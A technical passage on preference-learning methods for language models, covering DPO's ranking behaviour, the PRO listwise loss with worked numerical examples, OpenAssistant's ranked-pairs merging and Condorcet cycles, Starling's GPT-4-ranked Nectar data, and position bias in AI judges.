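Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH with DPO, three times each, to see how the order within pairs changed during training. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but when the held-out loss was at its lowest, fewer than 10% of the training pairs that started in the wrong order had flipped. DPO had mostly widened the gap in pairs that were already in the right order. These were training pairs, so the problem was not a failure to generalize.

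The last column of the Moon table helps explain this. DPO has to reduce the loss for A and D only from 0.69 to 0.51 before A overtakes D. For A and B, the loss has to fall to 0.036, and by then the pair gets only 7% of its original weight. Rafailov and colleagues described DPO as giving more weight to pairs that the model gets wrong. That is true if the implicit reward is used to judge the pair, but the implicit reward can rank a pair correctly while the model still gives the worse response a higher probability. At the start, every pair gets the same weight, regardless of which response is more probable.

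Yang and colleagues tested this with deliberately bad reference models. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained it on the remaining pairs with DPO or with their own method, CPO, which adds a margin by which the preferred response must lead. They measured win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a fixed alternative, corrected for judges' bias towards long answers. DPO scored between 15% and 17%, and CPO between 24% and 28%. When training started from the normal model, the scores were much closer, at 25.1% for DPO and 26.6% for CPO. That test used a different judge, so comparing the two sets of scores can't show how much the bad reference models hurt DPO.

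Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *FocalPO* that giving wrongly ordered pairs more weight produced worse results than ordinary DPO. Giving those pairs slightly less weight raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama 3 and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral. They identified wrong pairs by the implicit reward, so the experiment doesn't directly address the pairs that Chen and colleagues counted. The two changes in weight also differed greatly in size, so their effects are hard to compare. Still, pairs that a model persistently gets wrong may include many with doubtful labels.

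### Better ordering and better responses

Low ranking accuracy matters only if it makes a model's responses worse, and the RRHF experiments had already shown that PPO could improve responses without improving ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate while training Pythia-2.8B. Both rose at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and the loss on held-out data kept improving.

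Chen and colleagues then varied the weight of the reference model in the loss. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together when the weight was high, but moved in opposite directions when it was low and the policy moved further from its starting point. They suspect that training too hard to widen the gaps between responses damages the general writing ability the model gained in its initial training.

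Zhang and Ranganath, who both worked on the earlier paper, give a more general reason in *Preference learning made easy* (2025). Ranking accuracy does not measure how often the model would produce the responses it ranks. A policy could learn to rank A above D while shifting most of its probability to a new response that is worse than both. Its DPO loss would improve even though its win rate would fall. They recommend using win rate instead of the loss to decide which version of a model to keep.

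By the same reasoning, RLHF should do better than DPO, since it trains on responses the policy writes. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, RLHF fell well short of its theoretical win rate, even when they replaced the learned reward model with the judge that had labeled the data. DPO with a strong penalty performed about as well as theory predicted. Its objective was easier to optimize, although PPO's was closer to what people want from a model.

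The choice of pairs can also affect what DPO learns. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, so raising the probability of the first response lowers that of the second. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the second response, which is the best, the highest probability (0.48). With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and only five of each other pair, the second response's probability fell to 0.21, the lowest of the three, because the first response's many wins over the third pushed it down. Real language models are far more flexible, but the probabilities of their responses also depend on shared parameters. A full ranking contains every pair exactly once, so training on all its pairs avoids this kind of imbalance within a prompt.

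## PRO: training on the whole ranking

In June 2023, a month after DPO appeared, Feifan Song and colleagues at Peking University and Alibaba published *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, which introduced PRO. They objected that researchers with long rankings tended to split them into pairs. PRO instead applies a single loss to the whole ranking. Like RRHF, it scores each response by the policy's mean log-probability and has no reference model.

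### From one pair to the whole order

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model and puts the policy's score p in place of the reward. With responses numbered from best to worst, the loss for one pair is

L = −log [exp p(y₁) / (exp p(y₁) + exp p(y₂))]

For responses A and B in the Moon example, with scores of −1.2 and −1.0, this is 0.80. The next step adds all the other responses to the denominator, so that the best response competes with the rest at once:

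L = −log [exp p(y₁) / (exp p(y₁) + … + exp p(y_K))]

OpenAI's 2019 reward model had a loss of the same form, and both ignore the order of the responses that lost. To use that order too, PRO removes the best response, compares the second-best with those below it, and repeats until one response is left:

L = −Σ log [exp p(y_k) / (exp p(y_k) + … + exp p(y_K))]

The sum runs over k = 1 to K−1. For the four Moon responses it has three terms:

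- A against B, C and D: −log 0.246 = 1.40
- B against C and D: −log 0.398 = 0.92
- C against D: −log 0.401 = 0.91

Before rounding, they add up to about 3.24. This is the Plackett-Luce loss with mean log-probabilities as the scores. Under the untrained policy, the judge's order has a probability of 3.9%, slightly less than the 4.2% it would have by chance.

After deriving the PRO loss, Song's team noticed that it matched Plackett-Luce and called the match surprising. *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes PRO as training on the Plackett-Luce likelihood. Haldar and colleagues credit the PRO paper with the Plackett-Luce form of DPO, but Rafailov and colleagues had already written down that loss. It also differs from PRO in using implicit rewards. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) introduced an unrelated method also called PRO.

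RRHF's ranking loss, which ignores pairs already in the right order, was 0.7 for the same responses. Suppose training moves the scores of A, B, C and D to −1.0, −1.1, −1.2 and −1.5, which puts them in the right order. RRHF's ranking loss is then zero, but PRO's loss has only fallen to 2.70, and training on it keeps widening the gaps. For A to get 90% of the probability in the first contrast, its score has to be 3.3 above the other three. The scores are mean log-probabilities, which can't rise above zero, so even if the policy were certain of every token in A, the other scores would have to fall to −3.3 or below, a typical token probability of under 4%. Much of the reduction in PRO's loss therefore has to come from making the worse responses less probable, including ones that may be perfectly good text.

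PRO needs K−1 contrasts to train on a ranking of K responses, while a pairwise loss needs K(K−1)/2 comparisons. For nine responses, that means 8 instead of 36. The researchers also argued that this makes PRO more efficient, but it saves little computation, because the model can score each response just once with a pairwise loss too, as in InstructGPT.

### The SFT term

To keep the policy fluent, PRO adds the SFT loss for the best response, with a weight of 0.05(K−1)². The weight is 0.05 for two responses, 0.2 for three, 0.45 for four and 0.8 for five. As with RRHF, the effect of the SFT term depends on whether the code sums or averages the loss over tokens. If A has 40 tokens, the term contributes 21.6 when summed, far more than the ranking loss of 3.24, and 0.54 when averaged.

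PRO's SFT weight is 16 times as large with five responses as with two, so experiments that vary the length of the ranking also vary how much weight the loss gives to SFT on the top response.

### Scaling by the reward gap

The loss so far uses only the order of the responses. Song's team thought the penalty should also depend on how much worse a response is than the best one. They therefore divided each score by a temperature equal to one over the reward gap between that response and the top response in the contrast, which is the same as multiplying the score by the gap. The top response has no gap to itself, so PRO multiplies its score by the largest gap in the contrast.

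In the first contrast of the Moon example, the rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B, 0.5 for C and −1 for D. The push on B, C or D is its multiplier times its share of the probability, while the push on A is its multiplier times one minus its share.

| Response | Multiplier (reward gap to A) | Scaled score | Share | Push without temperature | Push with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 (the largest gap) | −3.60 | 0.05 | +0.75 | +2.85 |
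| B | 1 | −1.00 | 0.68 | −0.30 | −0.68 |
| C | 1.5 | −2.25 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| D | 3 | −3.30 | 0.07 | −0.27 | −0.21 |

D, the worst response, gets the lightest penalty, 0.21, when it should get the heaviest. B, the second-best response, gets 0.68. Adding the temperature more than doubled the penalty on B and reduced the penalty on D.

This happens because log-probabilities are negative. Multiplying D's score by 3 makes it more negative, which shrinks D's share of the probability faster than the multiplier increases the penalty. For a response with a mean log-probability of −1.1, the penalty in a given contrast is proportional to g × exp(−1.1g), where g is the reward gap. The penalty grows until g reaches 1/1.1, or about 0.9, and then shrinks. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.9 means about 71% of judges would choose the better response. All the gaps in the table are larger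 than 0.9. If the rewards were a tenth as large, the penalties on B, C and D would be 0.03, 0.04 and 0.07, which is the intended order.

This arithmetic uses an invented example and is not a finding of the PRO paper, which gives only the intended effect. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) likewise says the temperature scales each contrast in proportion to the reward gap. Whether the effect was reversed in the experiments depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. The problem doesn't arise with only two responses, because both scores have the same multiplier and a larger gap just makes the loss steeper around zero.

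D still gets the strongest downward push across the three contrasts, because it loses every time. With the temperature, the totals are +2.85 on A, +0.94 on B, +0.35 on C and −1.48 on D. Without it, they are +0.75, +0.30, +0.18 and −1.23, which sum to zero. The temperature therefore makes the upward pushes much larger than the downward ones. In any contrast among three or more responses, the top response has the largest multiplier, so the pushes can't add up to less than zero. The scaled loss partly serves the same purpose as the SFT term, since it favors raising the probability of good responses over lowering that of bad ones.

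### Results on Anthropic's comparisons

Song's team fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 161,000 pairs from HH. To get rankings of three responses, they added one from Alpaca-7B or ChatGPT to each pair and ranked the three with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. A different reward model scored the trained models' responses on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the average over the whole test set.

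| Training | HH pairs (K = 2) | With an Alpaca response (K = 3) | With a ChatGPT response (K = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the top response | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| RLHF | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
| RRHF | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

Without any training on HH, LLaMA scored 38.94, Alpaca 52.72 and ChatGPT 68.48. PRO with ChatGPT's responses brought a 7-billion-parameter model almost level with ChatGPT, at least as measured by this reward model.

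PRO beat DPO by 2.60 points on pairs. With K = 2, PRO has one contrast and is a pairwise loss, so this lead isn't evidence that longer rankings help. It must come from other differences, such as the use of mean log-probabilities or the SFT term. Nearly 90% of the lead came from the harmlessness conversations, where PRO scored 62.96 and DPO 54.43. On the largest set of helpfulness conversations the two were about equal, and on the set from Anthropic's initial model DPO was ahead, 50.13 to 48.51. Song's team suggested that harmlessness is easier to learn because it is mostly a matter of politeness and style, while helpful answers require knowledge that a small model lacks.

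With three responses, PRO scored slightly below DPO in the Alpaca setting and 3.87 points above it in the ChatGPT setting. The quality of the added response made a larger difference than the choice of loss. Adding ChatGPT's responses raised PRO's score by 12.62 points and SFT's by 15, even though SFT learns only from the top response in each list.

The RLHF baseline was weak. It beat SFT by only 0.10 points on pairs, and with ChatGPT's responses it scored five points below SFT. PPO had clearly improved every model in the RRHF experiments, so the RLHF runs here were probably poorly tuned. PRO's lead over them is therefore not good evidence that PRO can replace reinforcement learning.

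Human judges compared responses from the PRO model trained on pairs with the preferred responses in HH. PRO won 22.5% of the comparisons, tied 56.25% and lost 21.25%. The percentages for each part of the dataset are all multiples of five, which suggests about 80 comparisons in total, or 18 wins and 17 losses. Song's team wrote that humans significantly favored PRO, but its wins and losses were nearly equal. GPT-4 judged the same prompts and gave PRO 55% wins and 40.6% losses. Neither humans nor GPT-4 compared PRO with DPO or RRHF, so the only evidence that PRO beats them is one reward model's scores.

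### What the rest of the ranking adds

The ablations remove one part of PRO at a time, so they test whether using the whole ranking helps better than comparisons between methods, which change many things at once. Each cell below gives the reward, then BLEU, which measures the overlap in short word sequences between a model's response and a reference response.

| Version | HH pairs | With Alpaca | With ChatGPT |
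|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRO | 55.35 / 21.54 | 58.72 / 22.11 | 67.97 / 23.07 |
| First contrast only | same as full PRO | 58.11 / 21.10 | 67.75 / 22.80 |
| No temperature | 55.04 / 21.41 | 58.40 / 21.34 | 68.40 / 22.98 |
| No SFT term | 53.25 / 9.85 | 59.71 / 18.29 | 67.84 / 21.84 |
| Neither | 46.17 / 5.14 | 32.33 / 2.05 | 43.16 / 6.25 |

Keeping only the first contrast, the best response against the other two, lowered the score by 0.61 points in the Alpaca setting and 0.22 in the ChatGPT setting. Song's team took this as confirmation that the full order matters. BLEU fell too, so the direction is consistent, but the effect is small, and without error margins we can't tell whether a difference of 0.22 would appear again in a second run. With ChatGPT's responses, PRO beat SFT by 4.14 points, and the first contrast alone accounted for 3.92 of them. These rankings had only three responses,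 so the first contrast covers two of the three pairs. In a ranking of nine it would cover eight of 36, and the rest of the order might matter more.

The same row casts doubt on the researchers' claim that RRHF scored lower because its pairwise contrasts fail to capture global differences in a longer ranking. Yuan and colleagues designed RRHF to compare every pair, yet PRO with only its first contrast still beat it, by 58.11 to 55.39 and by 67.75 to 63.12. The gap more likely comes from the shape of the loss or the weight of the SFT term than from how much of the ranking each method used.

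Removing the temperature lowered the reward by about 0.3 points in two settings and raised it by 0.43 in the third. The paper's highest PRO score, 68.40, came from the version without it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* repeats a criticism from the paper on LiPO, a later method, that PRO learns only from the order of the responses and ignores the size of their scores. This is true only of the version without the temperature, which did about as well as the full version.

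The temperature mattered much more once the SFT term was removed. Without either, the model's text was very poor, and in the Alpaca setting its reward of 32.33 was below that of the original LLaMA. The researchers attribute this to the temperature protecting responses almost as good as the best one from too heavy a penalty. Another possible explanation is that, with three responses, the temperature makes the upward pushes larger than the downward ones. Removing the SFT term then reduced BLEU by only a few points, whereas with two responses the pushes cancel, and BLEU fell by more than half.

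### A test on math problems

*Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023), by Wang, Li and colleagues including Song, gives more evidence on the downward pushes. The researchers took 1,000 math word problems from GSM8K, generated eight solutions to each and had ChatGPT rate them from 1 to 10. They then trained LLaMA-7B on the ratings with several methods, each combined with ordinary SFT. The "constraint" in the last column blocks the downward pushes, so the ranking loss can only make better solutions more probable.

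| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 20.8% | – |
| RRHF | 7.5% | 25.5% |
| PRO | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| PRO without temperature | 7.2% | 25.4% |

The model performed worse after PRO than after SFT alone, and PRO without the temperature damaged it severely. PRO also scored below SFT on three other LLaMA models. PRO did teach the 7-billion-parameter model to order solutions. The model gave correct solutions a higher mean log-probability than incorrect ones 86.6% of the time, up from 68.7% after SFT. But its perplexity on correct solutions also rose from 1.6 to 2.3, meaning it assigned them lower probability.

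Wang and colleagues blamed the downward pushes. Even the lower-ranked solutions came from a competent model and were mostly sensible text, so making them less probable also harms the model's general ability to write solutions. Once the constraint removed those pushes, every method beat SFT and the temperature made almost no difference, which suggests that the temperature had helped mainly by limiting them.

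They thought it did so by penalizing solutions in proportion to how much worse they were. That is doubtful for ratings on a ten-point scale. A perplexity of 1.6 corresponds to a mean log-probability of −0.47, and at that value the penalty in a contrast is largest when the ratings differ by about two points. A solution rated eight points below the best would get a lighter penalty than one rated two points below.

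### Longer rankings

Song's team also extended the HH pairs to rankings of up to five responses. In one series of runs, all the added responses came from Alpaca, and in another, all came from ChatGPT. In a third, the team added one response each from Curie (a version of GPT-3), Alpaca and ChatGPT, in that order. In a fourth, they added responses in random order.

Longer rankings generally gave higher rewards, but the benefit depended on which model wrote the added responses. Adding one Alpaca response helped and adding more did little, whereas each additional ChatGPT response brought a gain. Variety also seemed to help, since adding one response from Curie and one from Alpaca worked better than adding two from Alpaca, even though Curie's responses were worse on average. The researchers concluded that varied bad examples teach a model what to avoid.

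The PRO paper called the gains from longer rankings exciting, since a reward model can rank extra responses cheaply. However, each added response also changed the best one available, as in the RRHF experiments. In PRO, it also raised the SFT weight. One response each from Curie, Alpaca and ChatGPT did almost as well as three from ChatGPT, as one would expect if a single ChatGPT response at the top of the list produced most of the gain.

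Responses from the model being trained were less useful. The researchers split the data into parts and, before training on each part, had the current model write one more response to every prompt and added it to the ranking. In the first version, the model quickly overfit the reward model, so they did not let the new response rank first. With that rule, adding the responses lowered the reward from 55.35 to 54.20 on HH pairs and from 58.72 to 57.44 in the Alpaca setting, but raised it from 67.97 to 68.36 in the ChatGPT setting.

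The researchers suspected that their 1.4-billion-parameter reward model was too small. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) later supported the idea that the choice of reward model matters. It reports a comparison of two LLaMA-7B models trained with PRO under the same settings, except that a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model ordered the response pairs for one and a 34-billion-parameter reward model ordered them for the other. On every test set, GPT-4 preferred the responses of the model trained with the larger reward model.

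### More responses or more prompts

When people can judge only a fixed number of responses, a project can collect long rankings for a few prompts or short rankings for many. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*. They added responses from Curie and Alpaca to HH pairs, ranked the responses with a reward model, and trained on rankings of different lengths. The table shows the average reward for LLaMA-7B. The first three rows each use 48,000 responses, and the last uses twice as many.

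| Prompts | Responses per prompt | PRO | SFT on the top response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 2 | 55.16 | 54.63 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 55.89 | 55.53 |
| 12,000 | 4 | 57.50 | 56.13 |
| 24,000 | 4 | 57.26 | 57.30 |

For the same number of responses, training on longer rankings worked better than training on more prompts. GPT-4's comparisons of the PRO models' responses gave the same result. Counting only responses leaves out the time people spend reading prompts, so the real advantage of longer rankings may be larger.

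Song and colleagues gave two reasons for the gain. More comparisons per prompt provide a clearer signal, and a longer list is more likely to contain a very good response. SFT also improved, though only the second reason can apply to it, because it trains only on the top-ranked response. At the fixed budget, going from two responses to four raised PRO by 2.34 points and SFT by 1.50. With OPT-1.3B, a smaller model trained three times in each setting, SFT gained more than PRO, 2.43 points compared with 1.52.

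The PRO paper concludes that PRO benefits more than SFT from additional responses, but this doesn't hold for its largest datasets. With 24,000 prompts, going from two responses to four raised LLaMA-7B's score by 2.10 points with PRO and 2.67 with SFT. With four responses to each of those prompts, PRO and SFT on the top response both scored 57.3 for LLaMA-7B, and SFT was slightly ahead for OPT-1.3B, at 56.27 to 55.96. The LLaMA results come from single runs, and PRO scored slightly higher with 12,000 prompts than with 24,000, so differences of a few tenths of a point are within the noise.

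## OpenAssistant and Starling: rankings by volunteers and by GPT-4

The PRO experiments made rankings longer by adding responses to existing pairs and sorting them with a small reward model. Two open projects from 2023 collected whole rankings from the start. In OpenAssistant, volunteers ranked replies that other volunteers had written. For Starling, GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt. Conflicting rankings were a problem for both projects, because people disagree and GPT-4 often orders the same responses differently when it ranks them again.

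### Volunteers ranking volunteers

OpenAssistant aimed to publish the kind of data that OpenAI had kept private. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers contributed to a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The messages form conversation trees. Each tree starts with a prompt, and volunteers playing the assistant write alternative replies to it. Other volunteers then continue the conversation from each reply.

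Volunteers ranked the replies to a message by dragging them into order on a web page. Under the guidelines, factual accuracy and helpfulness came first, and volunteers were not to rank by length. An admission of not knowing the answer belonged below a correct reply and above a false one. Volunteers could also mark all the replies as factually incorrect, which a ranking alone can't show because it puts one reply first even when all are false.

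Many of these rankings were probably short. The project changed its settings over time, but those in the paper allow at most two replies to a message and require three rankings, so the three rankings amount to three votes on the same pair.

Like InstructGPT's labelers, the volunteers were not representative of the public. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89% identified as male and the median age was 26. A small number of volunteers supplied a large share of the data.

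### Merging three rankings into one

InstructGPT usually had one labeler rank the replies to each prompt. Because preferences vary so much between people, OpenAssistant had several volunteers rank the same replies independently, then merged their rankings into one. Kilcher and colleagues don't report how often the volunteers agreed, so we can't compare their agreement with the 73% among InstructGPT's labelers.

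To merge the rankings, they used a voting method called ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. It has three steps:

1. For every pair of replies, count how many rankings favor each one.
2. Sort the pairs by the strength of the winning side, strongest first.
3. Accept the results in that order, skipping any that would form a cycle with results already accepted.

Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A ≻ B ≻ C and a third ranks them B ≻ A ≻ C. A and B each beat C 3–0, and A beats B 2–1. These results are consistent, so the merged ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C.

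The merged ranking doesn't record that A's lead over B was narrower than its lead over C. If a reward model trained on all three votes, the Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest with A about 0.69 points above B, since σ(0.69) is two-thirds. The merged ranking contains only a single win for A over B, so a model trained on it can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap.

OpenAssistant trained its reward models on the merged rankings with InstructGPT's pairwise loss and then ran PPO. In a tournament judged by language models, its 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model had an Elo rating of 979 after SFT and 1068 after PPO, which corresponds to the PPO version winning about 63% of comparisons with the SFT version. But its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 0.20 after SFT to 0.15 after PPO.

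Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the gains were less consistent than InstructGPT's partly because the volunteers ranked replies written by people. InstructGPT's labelers ranked responses from models, so its reward model learned to recognize the mistakes that models make. A reward model trained only on human writing has little opportunity to learn this.

The rankings were also useful without a reward model. A Falcon-40B model that OpenAssistant fine-tuned on only the top-ranked conversations reached 1192 in the same tournament, compared with 1110 for ChatGPT. But it did much worse than ChatGPT on other tests, scoring 0.26 to ChatGPT's 0.87 on a set of evaluations from OpenAI.

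### When majorities form a cycle

Ranked pairs has to skip a result when the majorities contradict one another. This can happen with just three volunteers and three of the Moon responses:

| Volunteer | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| 2 | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| 3 | C ≻ A ≻ B |

Volunteers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, volunteers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and volunteers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each volunteer's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences go in a circle, which is called a Condorcet cycle after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

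Ranked pairs normally skips the weakest result in a cycle, but these three are all 2–1. Any cycle among three responses has this form when there are three voters, so an arbitrary tie-break decides whether the merged ranking starts with A, B or C. In each case, the reward model trains on one comparison that two of the three volunteers would reverse. Training a Bradley-Terry model on all nine votes instead wouldn't help, because each response wins three of its six votes. The best fit gives all three the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of either response winning a comparison, though two-thirds of the volunteers prefer one of them.

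No other way of assigning scores would do better. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that a reward model score the majority's preferred response higher in each pair, by any margin. They prove that, if no pair is tied, such a model exists exactly when there are no Condorcet cycles. The cycle above would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Without cycles, the majority preferences form a single order, which the scores can follow.

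With three responses, a judge can rank them in six ways, and about 6% of the possible mixtures of those six rankings in a population produce a cycle. With many responses, a cycle becomes almost certain. For a panel of at least three labelers and n responses, Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The proof covers labelers who rank at random and labelers who choose as the Plackett-Luce model describes, provided the responses' strengths stay within fixed limits. Liu and colleagues conclude that RLHF cannot fully capture human preferences.

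That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. If labelers follow Plackett-Luce with a common set of strengths, a majority of the whole population always prefers the stronger response. A reward model can represent those preferences perfectly, and cycles appear only because a small panel's votes vary by chance. Cycles are also much rarer in short lists. Three volunteers who rank three responses at random produce a cycle one time in 18. If their rankings follow the strengths of A, B and C from the Moon example, they produce one about 2% of the time. Cycles persist in a large population only when groups of people want different things, as when a third of the population holds each of the three rankings in the table.

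Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, trains a network to predict which of two responses people prefer, instead of giving each response a single score. It then trains two policies against each other, training each to write responses that people prefer to the other's. For the three-volunteer cycle, the solution is to give each response a third of the time, because any fixed choice loses 2–1 to another response. Liu and colleagues prove that the solution is a single response only when that response beats every other by a majority. When fully optimized with a negligible KL penalty, RLHF tends to settle on one response whether or not such a response exists.

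### Seven responses ranked by GPT-4

Volunteers' time is limited, so the Starling team at UC Berkeley used GPT-4 to rank responses. The team's dataset, Nectar, has 183,000 prompts with seven responses each, which yield 3.8 million pairs, as The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback* reports. The responses came from GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, and small models from Mistral and Meta. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes Nectar as one of the first large datasets to rank more than two responses per prompt.

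GPT-4 tended to rank the responses it saw first and second above the rest. This is position bias, a judge's tendency to favor a response because of where it appears. *Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) reports that the Starling team used randomized pairwise comparisons to counter it. GPT-4 ranked each list only once, so the dataset has no record of how stable the rankings were.

In *Starling-RM-34B*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues describe a reward model trained on Nectar with the full Plackett-Luce loss, whereas InstructGPT split its rankings into pairs. Lambert mentions that the earlier 7-billion-parameter model used the same loss. The table shows how often each reward model scored the better response higher.

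| Test | 7B reward model | 34B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Human choices in Chatbot Arena | 76.2% | 80.7% |
| Truthfulness | 68.4% | 71.2% |
| Safety | 76.7% | 78.2% |

These figures are for two models of different sizes, both trained on whole rankings. The team didn't report results for a model trained on the 21 pairs from each list, so it's unclear from Starling whether the listwise loss helped.

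The chatbot, Starling-7B, started from Openchat 3.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. Reinforcement learning raised its score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded out of 10, from 7.81 to 8.09, and its win rate on AlpacaEval from 88.51% to 91.99%. At the time, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had scored higher on MT-Bench, according to the announcement *Starling-LM-7B*.

That was a remarkable result for such a small model in 2023, but GPT-4 judged both benchmarks and had also ranked the training data. The team warned that the 34B reward model was probably biased toward GPT-4's preferences, including those for long responses and certain formats. Starling-7B's performance on knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed the same or got slightly worse.

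### What fitting whole rankings gains

Earlier in 2023, Michael Jordan and two of Starling's developers, Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao, had worked out the theory behind Starling's loss function. They proved that fitting a reward model to whole rankings is more precise than fitting it to the pairs split from them, assuming that judges follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is linear in fixed features.

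The full fit's advantage over the pairwise fit depends on the responses. When they are all equally good, the standard variance formulas imply that the pairwise fit needs about 4% more rankings to match the full fit's precision when K = 3, 12% more when K = 7 and 14% more when K = 9. The figure never exceeds a third, however long the rankings are. If the advantage is similarly small for real responses, it would be hard to detect in experiments like PRO's, where a single run can shift the score by a few tenths of a point.

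Zhu and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the pairwise fit is at most

C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of ranked lists and C is a constant. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many lists. The bound measures error only in the directions that the comparisons cover, so it guarantees little about kinds of response that judges rarely saw.

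This gap matters when a policy trains on the estimated rewards. Suppose judges have compared A and B a thousand times, while another response, E, has appeared once and won by luck. E may get the highest estimated reward, and a policy that always picks the highest estimate will choose it. Collecting more comparisons of A and B won't correct the mistake. For pairwise data, Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which such a policy's expected shortfall from the best possible reward stays at 0.1 or more, however much data there is.

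Their remedy, called pessimism, is to have the policy maximize a lower estimate of the reward, with more subtracted for responses that the data covers poorly. If A's score is 1.0 with a margin of error of 0.1, and E's is 1.5 with a margin of 2, the policy picks A, since 0.9 is more than −0.5. The policy's shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for both ways of fitting the rankings, as long as the data covers good responses well enough.

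Zhu and colleagues suggest that regularization during policy training, such as InstructGPT's KL penalty, can serve the same purpose. OpenAI's overoptimized summaries are an example of the problem, since the comparisons contained almost no text like them. Choosing the right responses to rank, or keeping the policy close to them, may therefore matter more than gaining the last 12% of efficiency from each list.

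### Grades, comparisons and lists

A project can also rank responses by grading each one separately and sorting the grades. But an AI judge's grades can conflict with its direct comparisons about as often as people's do. Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's grades conflicted with its direct comparisons in 59.4% of about 42,000 cases. Ties inflate this figure too. Position bias caused some of them, because the researchers asked for each comparison in both orders and recorded "equal" whenever the answer changed.

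Some of the conflict arises because annotators tended to give higher grades to responses with more information, but to choose the more accurate response when they saw two side by side. Annotators also judged the responses in conflicting pairs to be closer in quality than those in consistent pairs.

GPT-3.5's comparisons matched the verdict of three people 60.5% of the time, almost as often as a fourth person's did (62.7%). A cheap AI judge therefore seems like a reasonable substitute for one more annotator, at least on a task where people agree so little.

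Comparing every pair is expensive, though. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 grades and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, each made in both orders. At those prices, grading five responses costs about 3 cents, and comparing all ten pairs costs about 13. Ranking the whole list in one query also saves money. In a simulation, *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) found that listwise ranking recovered the true order about as well as 24 rounds of pairwise comparison (correlations of 0.93 and 0.92), for an eighth of the cost. However, simulated judges may not have the biases that real ones show on long lists.

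### How stable an AI judge's rankings are

Devine tested this by having GPT-4 rank the same seven responses to each of 2,714 prompts, in 62 languages, five times. Only the order of the responses and the order in which GPT-4 had to discuss them changed between rounds. The same response came first all five times for only 8.4% of prompts, and last all five times for 20.2%. Both figures are far above chance (0.04%) but low for labels that are assumed to be correct during training. If all the lists were equally difficult, 8.4% would mean that GPT-4 ranked its most frequent top choice first about 61% of the time.

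Many of the responses were probably too similar to rank reliably. Devine gives the example of three differently worded answers that the capital of France is Paris. Nectar includes responses from weaker models, so its rankings may be more stable, but it has only one ranking per list, so nobody can tell which responses were ranked first by chance.

Devine then trained a version of Llama 3 8B on the best and worst response to each prompt, using ORPO, a method that trains on pairs. Training on the half of the prompts with the most consistent rankings matched or beat training on all of them in five of six languages. This supports repeating rankings, but the selected pairs may also have been more instructive, because GPT-4 ranks a list consistently when its responses differ clearly. The method trains on only one of the 21 pairs in each list, and repeats the rankings to choose that pair more reliably.

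Position bias was well known by then. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023) listed it among the weaknesses of AI judges, along with biases toward long answers and toward the judge's own answers. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, showed that with ChatGPT as the judge, changing only the order of the answers could make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions.

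Newer judges vary widely in how much response order affects them. In *EduBench* (2025), GPT-4o chose the first response three to seven times as often as the second, while the reasoning model QwQ chose each almost equally often. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was also fairly stable in *With a Grain of SALT* (2024). When the responses were reordered, its verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 to 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

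Reward models that reason before judging can still be sensitive to the order of the responses. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested RRM-7B, a small model of this kind, on pairs of responses from an instruction-following benchmark. It scored 75.8 with the responses in one order and 29.6 in the other. The average is 52.7, barely better than guessing. The paper's own judge, Rubric-ARM, was trained with responses in random order and was much more stable.

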